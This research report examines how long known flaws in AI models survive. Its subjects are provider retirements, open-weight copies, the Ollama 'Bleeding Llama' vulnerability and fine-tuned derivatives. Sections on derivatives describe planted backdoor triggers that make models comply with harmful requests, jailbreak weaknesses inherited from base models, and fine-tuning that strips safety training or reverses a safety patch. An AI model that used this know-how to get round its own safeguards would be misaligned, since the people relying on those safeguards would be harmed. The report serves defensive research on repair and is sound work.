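A sudden shutdown breaks the products of customers who would have moved if they'd had time, so providers have good reason to give generous notice of an ordinary retirement. The case for shorter notice is stronger when a model has a dangerous flaw, because customers can keep using the flawed version until it is shut down.

In Kim's study, the two researchers found that about 8% of real migrations involved a silent failure, in which the program kept running without showing the error. One application for identifying dog breeds identified every user's dog as a golden retriever. The same kind of failure could cause harm in an application that screens medical notes.

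Hurried replacements carry risks too. Only 4.5% of the commits that Kim matched mentioned any kind of test suite, so most developers seem to have changed the model's name without testing the new model. A customer who pinned a version to test changes carefully gets little benefit from it if the change is an emergency.

Scientists can permanently lose access to a model when its provider shuts it down. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 20,575 language-processing papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34% of the papers had used at least one model that its provider had since shut down, and for 1,348 papers every such model was gone. Nobody can rerun experiments on the retired models through an official service. Researchers also can't study any flaws in those models unless the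 provider gives them private access to the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights.

Redirecting requests to a replacement model lets the provider retire the old one on the chosen day, usually without breaking the customer's product. But the customer gets a model they haven't tested, which is what they pinned a version to avoid. The product may still stop working, too. When Google redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it warned customers that the replacement no longer supported some settings the old model had accepted.

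Providers seem to lose few customers when they retire a model. Only 8% of the migrations whose destination Kim could identify went to a different company, and the share was no higher among developers who reported that something had broken. Kim concludes that longer notice would cost providers little. The low share also suggests that a provider has little commercial reason to delay shutting down a model with a dangerous flaw.

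For a serious flaw, the provider should probably filter what it can on the first day, email the affected customers, and redirect or shut down the version within weeks. Waiting six months instead of two would leave the flaw in use for four more months, and on Kim's figures most of the customers who eventually moved would still have missed the deadline. For a minor flaw, such as poor reading of images, breaking thousands of products would do more harm than the flaw, so the provider can reasonably leave pinned customers alone until the normal retirement date.

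## Self-hosted and open-weight copies

The maker of an open-weight model can't set a shutdown date for downloaded copies and usually doesn't know how many there are. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of AI models running on privately controlled machines, describes weights as files that people copy, compress, retrain and build into systems that "the releasing lab will never observe".

### What the maker can do

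The maker can publish a corrected model, put a warning on the download page or take the page down. Taking the page down stops downloads from there, but other sites may still offer the same file. Ollama users, for example, can download models from Ollama's own library, so a correction has to reach that library too.

Some copies might get a correction automatically. Many programs download a model by name from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models. The site keeps a history of each model's files, and a developer can pin one version. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 12% of projects do this, and reports the same in its own data. If the maker replaced the weights under the same name, projects that hadn't pinned a version would get the corrected one the next time they downloaded the model again.

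This mechanism is much weaker than an alias on a hosted model. A machine that keeps using its saved copy doesn't get the update. Makers also often publish an improved model under a new name, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and then even an unpinned project stays on the old model until somebody edits its code.

### The serving program and the weights

A self-hosted model needs weights and a program to run them, and either can have a flaw. The serving program, such as Ollama, loads the weights, receives requests and does the calculations that produce the answers.

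A flaw in the serving program is an ordinary software bug. Its maintainers fix the code and release a new version, and the owner installs it and keeps using the same model. Heartbleed is the closer precedent for this kind of flaw.

Flawed weights are harder to repair because there is no faulty line of code to correct. If a model explains poisons whenever a request looks like a chemistry exam, that behaviour comes from a great many weights acting together. The maker usually has to train the model further and publish new weights. These may also change how the model answers unrelated questions, so a careful owner has to test them before installing them.

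The software that runs a model and the model's weights have to be repaired separately. An owner who installs every Ollama update can still be running flawed weights from two years ago.

### Bleeding Llama

The best-documented recent flaw in a serving program is in Ollama. The data-security company Cyera disclosed it in May 2026, and its *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a mistake much like the one behind Heartbleed. Ollama did not check the size that a model file gave for its contents, so a file that overstated its size could make the program read adjacent memory. An attacker could then retrieve what was there, including users' conversations and secret keys for other services.

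The attacker needed no password because Ollama doesn't require one. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that users have been requesting built-in access control since October 2023, and that the maintainers have told them to put a separate program in front of Ollama instead.

Cyera reported the flaw to the maintainers on 2 February 2026. On 25 February they acknowledged it and shared a proposed fix, which is in version 0.17.1. The next day Cyera's researcher warned them that releasing a fix without labelling it as a security patch would leave users unaware of the urgency.

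The flaw also needed a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number that security teams and their tools use to recognise a flaw. At the maintainers' request, the researcher applied on 2 March to MITRE, which assigns many of these numbers, and was still waiting on 26 April. Cyera then approached Echo, another organisation that can issue them, and had an identifier two days later. The identifier became public on 1 May, 65 days after the maintainers had shared the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a database that automated tools use to check software for known flaws, dates from 4 May.

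For those two months, attackers could have worked out the flaw from the public code, while most owners had no particular reason to upgrade. In the Java projects that Hasan and colleagues studied, silent fixes had about half the early adoption of openly labelled ones. The delay also makes it unclear when an adoption curve should begin. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), another vulnerability record, gives 25 February as the date the flaw became public, but few owners could have heard of it before May.

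### How many servers were at risk

Cyera put the number of Ollama servers reachable from the internet at about 300,000, and The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers". But some reachable servers presumably no longer had the flaw, because their owners had upgraded between February and May. The 300,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with other counts.

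| Who counted | What they counted | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| LeakIX | Open servers in its scan, February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses answering on 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | All addresses seen in the year to that date | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | All hosts seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| Cyera | Servers exposed in May 2026 | about 300,000 |

Much of the difference comes from the period covered. Of the addresses that Xu and colleagues recorded, 26% appeared on only one day, and the typical address appeared on five days. The total number seen in a year is therefore more than nine times the number online on the last day. Cyera doesn't explain how it counted. It may have added up servers over a long period or included some that the other scans couldn't find, such as those on non-standard ports. Its figure of 300,000 therefore isn't a reliable count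 of the flawed servers online at once.

An ordinary Ollama installation accepts connections only from its own machine by default, according to both GCVE and Xu and colleagues. Cyera's statement that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default therefore seems to be wrong for ordinary installations. The official Docker version, a ready-made package for servers, does accept connections from the network when the owner follows the standard instructions. Many private copies are therefore safe from strangers, but scans can't detect them, so nobody can count how many have the fix.

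### Servers that never upgrade

No published scan appears to show how many Ollama servers have the Bleeding Llama fix. Xu and colleagues ended their daily scans 12 days before the maintainers shared the fix. Their data on five earlier flaws is the best available guide.

Fewer than 3% of the affected addresses had upgraded by the end. About 32% to 70% of them, depending on the flaw, were still online and running a flawed version, and many others had disappeared. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses also appeared with versions older than the fix.

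One of the five, "Probllama", lets an attacker take control of the server. Ollama's maintainers fixed it in 2024 with version 0.1.34, yet the share of servers on affected versions rose from 7.9% to 9.3% over the year to February 2026. The most common version over that year was 0.1.33, the last one before the fix. A separate scan by LeakIX found a similar share, with roughly 1,000 of 12,269 servers affected, or 8%.

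Xu and colleagues suspect that people set up a server by copying a standard recipe and then leave it alone. An old recipe would keep producing flawed servers even if many existing owners upgraded. Some of the servers could also be decoys, as with the later Heartbleed counts.

The share of servers affected by the newer flaws fell faster. For one that let attackers bypass a login check, it fell from 61% to 41% in two months, and for another it more than halved in seven months. If Bleeding Llama followed the same pattern, the affected share would halve in roughly four to six months. This would happen mostly because new servers start with a recent version, so servers left running without an update would stay vulnerable.

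### How often developers replace a model

These rates are slow even though the repair is fairly easy. The closest evidence for flawed weights is how often developers change the models their software uses.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that load models from Hugging Face. Starting from each project's first use of a model, they compared every release with the next, which gave 2,814 comparisons. The models changed in 14.4% of these comparisons and the libraries in 38.1%.

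Most of the changes projects made to their use of models wouldn't remove a flaw. Of 1,426 changes, 88.6% were additions, in which a project started using another model or used an existing one in another place. Another 8.3% were removals, and 3.1% replaced one model with another. In series of releases where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. Library changes were more balanced, with 38% additions, 23% removals and 39% updates to a newer version.

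These figures give a rough estimate of how long a model stays in a project. Projects removed a model in 47 of the 2,814 comparisons and replaced one in 25, so they dropped a model in at most 72 comparisons, or 2.6%. If each model has a 2.6% chance of being dropped at every release, half will be gone after about 27 releases. For a project with monthly releases, that is more than two years.

The true time could well be longer. The researchers counted a removal whenever a project used a model in fewer places, even if the project still used it elsewhere. A project that drops one of its five models also still uses the other four.

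Other problems with the data could make the estimate too long. Libraries have version numbers, so their updates are easy to see, but only 16% of the models had any sign of a version in their names. If a maker uploads corrected weights under the same name, the project's code doesn't change and the researchers can't see the update. They could also miss a switch made in a settings file. The comparison with libraries is somewhat unfair because the largest category of library change is almost invisible for models.

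Developers recorded a reason for 328 of the model changes. They wanted new functions in 120 cases and better testing in 107, which often meant adding a second model to check how the software handled the first. Only four changes were due to poor or inconsistent output, and 11 were due to an update to the model or a related library. Developers evidently rarely replace a model because it is faulty, perhaps partly because makers seldom announce a fault and offer a corrected version.

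These were active projects with regular releases, so they should replace models faster than average. But the model they added most often was bert-base-uncased, a small, older language model that some projects use only to split text into pieces. A company whose main product depends on a large chat model would probably be more attentive to that model's faults.

### Old models on servers

The internet scans also provide evidence that people keep old models. SentinelLABS, working with the scanning company Censys, found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families whether it counted observations, hosts or the days each host was online.

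The comparison was between three ways of counting, so it doesn't prove that the leading models stayed the same for 293 days. SentinelLABS does mention, though, that the rankings stayed stable as the number of hosts grew. Xu and colleagues also had Llama and Qwen2 in the first two places, but Gemma3 was third and Gemma2 wasn't in their top ten.

A model family is too broad a category for tracking a flaw, because every owner could move from one Llama version to the next without changing the family's rank. The names of individual models are more useful. The ten most common included Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, each with about 3% of all model observations, so many owners had evidently kept an older version after newer ones came out. The average number of models in each SentinelLABS observation also rose from three in March to four by the end of the year, which fits the pattern of addition in the open-source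 projects.

However, a stored model may not be in use. SentinelLABS found that machines on home and telecom networks held more models on average but were less often running one when scanned. Some of the old Llama copies are probably unused. They would do no harm unless someone started using them again, but on an open server a stranger could do that.

### Flagged models still in code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for uses of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models (22%) in public code on GitHub, at 21,313 places in 5,040 projects. They also found 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face that referred to flagged models.

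Few of these flaws seem to involve a model's output. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as numbers, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's code. Of the 289 flagged models the researchers examined more closely, 237 had this kind of loading flaw and 59 had unsafe operations that could run when someone used the model. A few had both, and none had a hidden backdoor.

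A flaw in the file format falls somewhere between a software bug and flawed weights. Someone can save the same weights in a safer format without changing the model's answers. Developers can often protect themselves too. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where code loaded a flagged file unsafely, and in 261 of them the developers had left out or switched off a protection that the loading software offered. Many of these projects could have fixed the problem with a small change to their code.

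The 22% is the share of flagged models that appear somewhere in public code, not a survival rate. The other 78% may never have appeared there. To measure survival, the researchers would have needed to list the projects using each model on the day the database flagged it, then check how many still used it later. They took a single snapshot, which can't show whether the number of references was rising or falling.

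Not every reference means that someone is at risk. The flagged model with the most references, 976, is a test file that developers use mainly in automated checks. Other references may be in abandoned projects. But the search couldn't cover private code, where companies keep most of their products.

### Evidence that models go out of use quickly

Model use in research papers suggests a much faster turnover. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them. An automatic classifier separated the papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose for some years after release, peaked and then fell.

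This cycle has become shorter. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of models released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak, and finds that lifespans are 23% shorter with each later release year. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half the lifespan of the earlier one. Release year predicted lifespan better than whether the weights were open.

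The newest models might seem short-lived partly because the study could estimate a lifespan only for models whose use had already peaked, which for recent releases means the ones that peaked early. Trišović checked for this by setting a minimum age for models, and the trend remained.

This definition has a more serious problem for estimating how long a flaw survives. It ends a model's lifespan while up to half of its peak use continues, so it leaves out the slow decline in use, where most of a flaw's later exposure lies. Annual counts of papers also measure new work, not existing installations. If a hospital still runs a system it built on a 2021 model, that system may have contributed to one paper years ago and none since.

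The fast and slow results can both be right. Researchers choose a newer model for their next project, while older software still runs the model it was built with. A flawed model's share of requests could fall quickly even though most copies remain, as on the Lightning network, where the nodes that were slow to upgrade held little of the capacity. But scientists have unusual reasons to want the latest model, so their habits are weak evidence about how fast companies replace old models.

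### The missing curve

Nobody appears to have measured a full patch-adoption curve for flawed model weights by following a fixed group of copies from the day the defect became public and recording when each owner installed a corrected version.

Such a study would be possible for servers open to the internet, though a scan couldn't reach copies on private networks. It would need a publicly known defect, a corrected release and a way to tell the corrected file from the flawed one. A model's name isn't enough, because both files can have the same name, but a scan could distinguish them by recording a digital fingerprint of each file.

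Until someone does this, the hazard for flawed weights has to be put together from three separate rates:

h(t) = c(t) + r(t) + d(t)

Here c is the rate at which owners install a corrected version, r is the rate at which they replace the model for some other reason, and d is the rate at which they switch the copy off. The open-source projects give a rough idea of r. The rate at which Ollama servers disappeared is an upper limit for d on exposed machines, since some of those servers only changed address.

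No one has measured c directly. Replacing weights usually takes more work than upgrading Ollama, so among owners of exposed servers c is probably no higher than the very low upgrade rate that Xu and colleagues found. A company with its own engineers, such as Proton, might install a correction within days. A cautious estimate should include a case where c is zero and each flawed copy lasts until its owner replaces it or switches it off for an unrelated reason.

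## Whether a fix reaches fine-tuned and compressed copies

A fine-tuned or compressed copy is a separate file of weights, so fixing the base model doesn't change it. The copy's owner has to fine-tune or compress the fixed model again, or repair the copy directly, and then test whether the flaw is gone.

### A shallow, wide family tree

When someone makes a new AI model from an existing one, the existing model is called the parent. A model with no parent is a root. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and followed the fine-tuning links from the models those applications used. They found 109,211 models, 90% of which descended from 161 roots. Most of the family trees were no more than two steps deep, but one was 40 steps deep.

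*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models then on the site. It reports 191,072 fine-tuning links between a parent and a child, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three. These counts leave out merged models, so each fine-tuned model has only one parent. Subtracting each count from the one before it therefore shows that about 79% of the fine-tuned models were one step from their root, 16% were two steps away and 6% were further. The paper also counts nearly 120 million sibling pairs, or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tuned model, an average that is so high because a few parents have thousands of children.

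Software chains are deeper than chains of derived models. In the applications that Ma and colleagues studied, the most common depth for a chain of libraries was seven, and Log4j too was usually several levels down. The owner of a typical derived model can therefore start as soon as the maker publishes a corrected base, without waiting for other people to act. But thousands of owners have to do this separately, and it takes each of them more work than updating a library.

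Some people who maintain these copies won't know that they need to apply the fix. Tools can read a program's libraries from a file, but a model's ancestry is known mainly from what its uploader wrote. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had documentation labelled as automatically generated. Both studies miss derivatives that companies keep private and those whose uploaders didn't record the parent.

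Models also lack a standard public catalogue of flaws like the one for software. Ma and colleagues searched discussion pages instead, and kept only 8.9% of the possible problem reports after checking them by hand.

### Why the correction doesn't pass down

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a derivative by the calculation that produced it. In simplified form,

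θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D)

where θ stands for a model's weights, FT for the fine-tuning procedure and D for the training data. The owner ran this calculation once, on the old parent. If the maker publishes a corrected parent, θ_child stays the same until somebody runs it again.

Suppose a law firm has fine-tuned a model on its own contracts. If a library in the firm's software has a flaw, a programmer changes a version number, rebuilds the program and tests it, without changing the firm's own code. If the base model has the flaw, the firm has to repeat its fine-tuning on a corrected model, which takes the original fine-tuning data and computing power, and then retest everything the model does. A firm that downloaded its fine-tuned model from a stranger probably doesn't have that data.

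Compressed copies are easier to remake. Compression usually stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and repeating it takes little or no training data. Remaking these copies could fix a good part of the models derived from a flawed one. Of the 18 models derived directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, 13 were compressed copies. However, a compressed copy of a fine-tuned model can't be fixed this way until someone repairs the fine-tuned model.

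Owners who fine-tuned with an adapter have the nearest equivalent to changing a version number. In this kind of fine-tuning, of which LoRA is the best-known method, the base weights stay fixed and training produces a small set of extra weights, called the adapter. An owner who kept the adapter separate from the base weights could attach it to the corrected base. But the adapter was trained to work with the old weights and may not work as well with the new ones, so the owner would still have to test the combination.

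### Flaws seem to outlast corrections

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could remove a flaw by accident, but the evidence suggests that this is unusual. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models inherit their base model's weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned for computer security and found that fine-tuning had mostly specialised structures already in the base model. It had also created new weaknesses that standard tests missed.

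Hidden triggers are especially persistent. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that made models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse, then tried to remove the triggers with ordinary further fine-tuning. On a Llama model, the triggers initially worked on 91% to 99% of harmful requests, depending on the kind of trigger and the model's task. After the fine-tuning, they still worked on more than 90% of requests in 18 of 20 cases, and the lowest figure was 78%. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose would presumably weaken them even less.

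Corrections are more fragile. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) changed particular facts in models by adjusting some of the weights, a method called "knowledge editing", and then fine-tuned the edited models on other tasks. Averaged over three models, full fine-tuning cut the success rate of the edits by 38% and LoRA cut it by 29%. The reduction from full fine-tuning ranged from less than 5% for GPT-J to about 74% for Llama 2. In one set of 1,000 edits to Llama 2, the success rate fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA and to 24% after full fine-tuning.

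Wen and Zhang (2025) found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that fine-tuning makes a model forget edited facts much more readily than what it learned in its original training. If the same is true of behaviour, a flaw from the original training will tend to survive fine-tuning, while a small correction added later will tend to be lost. Edited facts are only a rough guide to behaviour. Safety training is a closer comparison because, like a fix for a flaw, it is a correction that the maker adds after the original training.

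In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety-trained models on harmless data and measured how often each then complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After database queries | After school maths | After summarising chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 18.5% | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 29.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 33.9% |

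So even an owner who fine-tunes again from the corrected base may lose part of the correction. Wen and Zhang found that edits last better if the layers that hold them stay frozen during fine-tuning. A maker who publishes a correction could help by listing the layers it changed.

Results for publicly released models are more mixed. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public derivatives with the safety-trained models they came from, using scores from 0 to 100. The eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety. One of the eight was actually the version from before safety training, and without it the average drop is 3.1 points. Another scored six points higher. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were about as safe as their base but refused far more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately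 included some unsafe ones, so these averages don't describe derivatives in general.

### Repairing a derivative directly

An owner who can't repeat the fine-tuning can try to repair the finished model. Researchers published several methods for this in 2026, suited to different faults.

**Patcher** removes a hidden trigger, starting from a single report of a bad answer. It measures how strongly each word of the reported prompt affected the probability of that answer, and treats the most influential words as the trigger. It then inserts those words into other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them. A penalty limits changes to the model's behaviour on harmless requests and on harmful requests without the trigger.

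Gao and colleagues tested the method on Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 7 or 8 billion weights. On Llama, the trigger's success rate fell from at least 91% to between 0% and 5%. Accuracy on the model's own task fell by one to five percentage points, averaging about two. Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the examples containing it, the trigger still worked at least 88% of the time. Without the penalty, accuracy on a task with two possible answers fell to 49%, no better than guessing.

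Patcher can only remove a trigger that appears in the report. When the researchers planted two separate triggers, they needed a second round of repair. They planted every trigger during fine-tuning, so they didn't test a derivative that had inherited one from its base model. If the method also works on inherited triggers, the maker of a flawed base model could publish the trigger, and every owner of a derivative could run the repair with a few hundred examples.

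**Single-example repair**, the method in *Safety at One Shot*, trains the damaged model for ten rounds on one harmful request paired with a refusal. The researchers found that different refusal examples push the weights in nearly the same few directions, so one example has most of the effect of many. They first damaged the models by adding 100 harmful examples to the database data. The repair then cut compliance with harmful requests from 97% to 0% on Llama, from 98% to 17% on Mistral and from 99% to 10% on Qwen. It took a minute or two, and performance on the models' own tasks changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPT-4.1, damaged by harmless fine-tuning alone, compliance fell from 12.4% to 0%, though OpenAI's service required ten examples instead of one.

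These repairs brought the rates for Mistral and Qwen back to slightly below their levels before any fine-tuning (24% and 12%). The method therefore restores safety that fine-tuning damaged but does much less about weaknesses already in the base model.

The evidence on removing hidden triggers conflicts. Zhang, He and colleagues report that a repair using one example cut a trigger's success rate on Llama from 93% to 0%. Gao and colleagues tested a repair they call OneShot, apparently the same method, and in most cases the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time. Gao's team planted its triggers with 5,000 harmful examples and Zhang's team used 200, which may explain the difference. Until someone settles this, an owner shouldn't rely on a single example to remove a trigger.

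The **Safety Direction Adapter** is a patch that requires no training, and an owner can attach it to any derivative of the same safety-trained base model and remove it again. To build it, Han and Takahashi ran harmful and harmless prompts through the base and recorded its internal activity. In each layer, the difference between the average activity on the two sets of prompts gives a direction, v. The patch adds λv(vᵀW) to certain weight matrices W, which strengthens the part of the layer's output that already points along v. The number λ, set at 0.2 or 0.4, controls how much.

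The table gives the average change in points, with positive numbers always meaning an improvement.

| Derivatives of | Models | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
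| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patched models are safer but refuse more harmless requests, and for the largest models the losses slightly outweigh the gains. Three of the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives also got worse overall. The patch is derived from how the base model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so it would probably miss the harmful requests that the base misses. For example, if the base doesn't detect a dangerous request that looks like a chemistry exam, strengthening its refusals may not help.

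Still, this is the only one of the three repairs that a maker could prepare once and give to everyone downstream. But applying the same patch in reverse would weaken a model's refusals, so Han and Takahashi recommend a staged release.

### Deciding that a model is fixed

One message was enough to test a server for Heartbleed, but a behavioural flaw in an AI model appears only some of the time, so one good answer is weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

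Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 relevant prompts. The chance of seeing no fault in n independent trials is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 trials that chance is 37%, so a model with the fault would often pass. It falls to 5% at 2,995 trials. An owner who runs about 3,000 trials without a fault can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the rate to be ruled out gives roughly the number of fault-free trials needed for that confidence. If the owner decides in advance to allow one fault, the test needs about 4,700 trials.

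Even then, "below 1 in 1,000" may not be good enough, because a product that handles a million such prompts a day could still produce nearly 1,000 faulty answers.

The same arithmetic applies to published repairs. *Safety at One Shot* reports 0% for the repaired Llama on 330 harmful requests, so the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. That is a large improvement on 97%, but it doesn't show that the fault is gone.

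The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Three thousand ordinary prompts would reveal nothing about a hidden trigger, but once the trigger is public, the owner can test it in many different requests. For the chemistry-exam flaw, the trials have to cover many wordings, since asking one question 3,000 times tests only that question. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* recommends comparing the derivative with its base and focusing the tests on the kinds of input where they differ most.

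Another AI model usually decides whether each answer is faulty. Han and Takahashi used three AI judges, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Relying on one judge instead of the majority could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss. In a 3,000-trial test that allows no failures, a judge that wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000 would fail a perfectly repaired model 95% of the time, so people need to check the flagged answers. A judge that misses a fifth of the real faults raises the number of trials needed to about 3,750.

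To plot a patch-adoption curve for derivatives, researchers therefore need to define "repaired" in advance, including the prompts, the number of trials and the highest acceptable fault rate. A derivative whose fault rate had fallen from 10% to 0.5% would count as repaired under a limit of 1%, but not under a limit of 0.1%.

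## Where models differ from software

Using a curve from Heartbleed or Log4Shell to estimate how long a known flaw in an AI model would survive assumes that a fix exists, that owners want it, that it changes little else, and that flawed copies disappear mainly because owners install it. These assumptions held fairly well for OpenSSL and Log4j. Each of them can fail for a model, and the failures don't all shift the estimate in the same direction.

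### Switching to a better or cheaper model

Almost nobody got rid of Log4Shell by switching to another logging library, probably because a program gains little from the switch. But people do switch models to get better answers or a lower price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. According to the article, businesses can use cheaper models for routine coding, summarising and customer service. A company that switches to save money also gets rid of any flaw that only the old model had, even if nobody there knew about the flaw.

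In the hazard for self-hosted weights, r is the rate of such replacements, alongside c for installed corrections and d for copies switched off. Counting every replacement as a repair is too generous, because the new model may have the same flaw. If q is the share of replacements without it, the hazard becomes

h(t) = c(t) + q · r(t) + d(t)

Suppose corrections alone would halve the number of flawed copies in 600 days, and replacement alone would do the same if every new model were sound. If nobody switches a copy off, the half-life of the flawed copies is 300 days when all new models are sound (q = 1), 400 days when half are (q = 0.5), and 600 days when none are (q = 0).

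The value of q depends on the flaw. If someone planted a trigger in one maker's training data, q should be close to 1 for customers who switch to another maker. It is probably lower for those who upgrade to the same maker's next model, which may have learned from the same documents. For weakness to jailbreaks, which many models share, q may be close to 0.

A new model also often takes over only part of the old one's work. Axios describes companies keeping premium models for their hardest problems, and the developers of open-source projects added models far more often than they replaced them. In such cases the old model and its flaw stay in use.

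Replacing a model removes a flaw that only that model has, so a survival curve based on software flaws overestimates how long such a flaw lasts if it ignores replacement. Replacement makes little difference when most models share the flaw.

### A fix that changes everything else

A replacement model may answer every question a little differently, whereas a website's visitors would have noticed no change after the Heartbleed patch. A new model can also cost more to run. According to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026), version 4.7 of Anthropic's Claude came with a new tokenizer, which splits text into the units customers pay for. Claude used more units as a result, which amounted to a price rise.

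Careful owners therefore test a new model before they adopt it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly advise makers of open-weight models to repeat the relevant safety tests after any material change in a model's data, training, design or tools, rather than rely on earlier results. A hospital that applied the same rule to a model it uses couldn't install a correction on the day it came out.

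If testing takes D days, those owners' curve stays at 100% until day D and then begins to fall. Sixty days of testing would lengthen a half-life of 308 days by about a fifth. But an operator who would have patched a library in five days would take 65 days for a model, 13 times as long. The delay therefore matters most for the owners who patch fastest, and it falls in the early weeks, when attacks are most likely to start. A curve for models might lack the steep early drop in the Heartbleed curve.

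No one seems to have measured how many owners wait for this reason. They may be a minority, since few developers in Kim's study seem to have tested their replacement models. Other users don't want the replacement at all, like the paying ChatGPT customers who persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. An estimate based on a software curve is too short for anyone who tests first or refuses the replacement.

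### Owners who want the flaw

Heartbleed put server owners at risk of attack by other people, so they had a reason to install the patch. A person who keeps a model because it explains how to make poisons is both owner and attacker, and would have no reason to install a correction that removed those explanations.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many users of such models need little skill because, as Tse and colleagues point out, an expert team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. The largest models are harder to misuse in this way because they need a lot of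 computing power to run.

These owners are easy to miss in an average. Suppose one copy in 1,000 belongs to someone who will never give it up, and the other copies have a constant half-life of one year. After ten years only 0.2% of all the copies are left, but about half of those belong to people who want the flaw.

The number of remaining copies of a flawed model matters less than the number of unpatched servers, because one copy can supply everybody who wants it. If 1,000 people hold a dangerous model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance that all of them delete it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

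But people who misuse models also want better ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Its maker, Z.ai, trained it specifically to find security vulnerabilities, and it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of that skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

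A hacker therefore has little reason to keep a two-year-old open model. The old copies may fall out of use, but newer models have the same ability. Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to have it, so it isn't a flaw in that model. If another maker considered the ability a flaw and removed it from its own model, that would achieve little if people could download GLM-5.3 instead.

A software repair curve greatly underestimates how long a flaw would survive in copies of a model used for deliberate misuse. Adjusting the half-life will not correct the estimate, which needs to assume a repair rate of zero for these copies.

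### Flaws that nobody can fix yet

Heartbleed and Log4Shell each had a first fix within a day of disclosure. Some flaws in models still have no reliable fix, so the decline that comes from users adopting one can't begin.

The clearest case is dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues explain that it is difficult to remove something a model has learned. Researchers have tried "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget a subject. According to Tse and colleagues, these methods hide the knowledge without removing it, and researchers have broken leading ones by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if a model really has forgotten something, a user can supply the missing information in the prompt.

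Refusals have the same weakness. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences against such tampering last for several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests. They add that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Whether a fix exists can therefore depend on who has the copy. Suppose the maker of the model that explains poisons in chemistry exams trains it to refuse such questions. That may be a good fix for a tutoring company whose students would only come across the answers by accident, but a poisoner who has the weights can train the refusal away.

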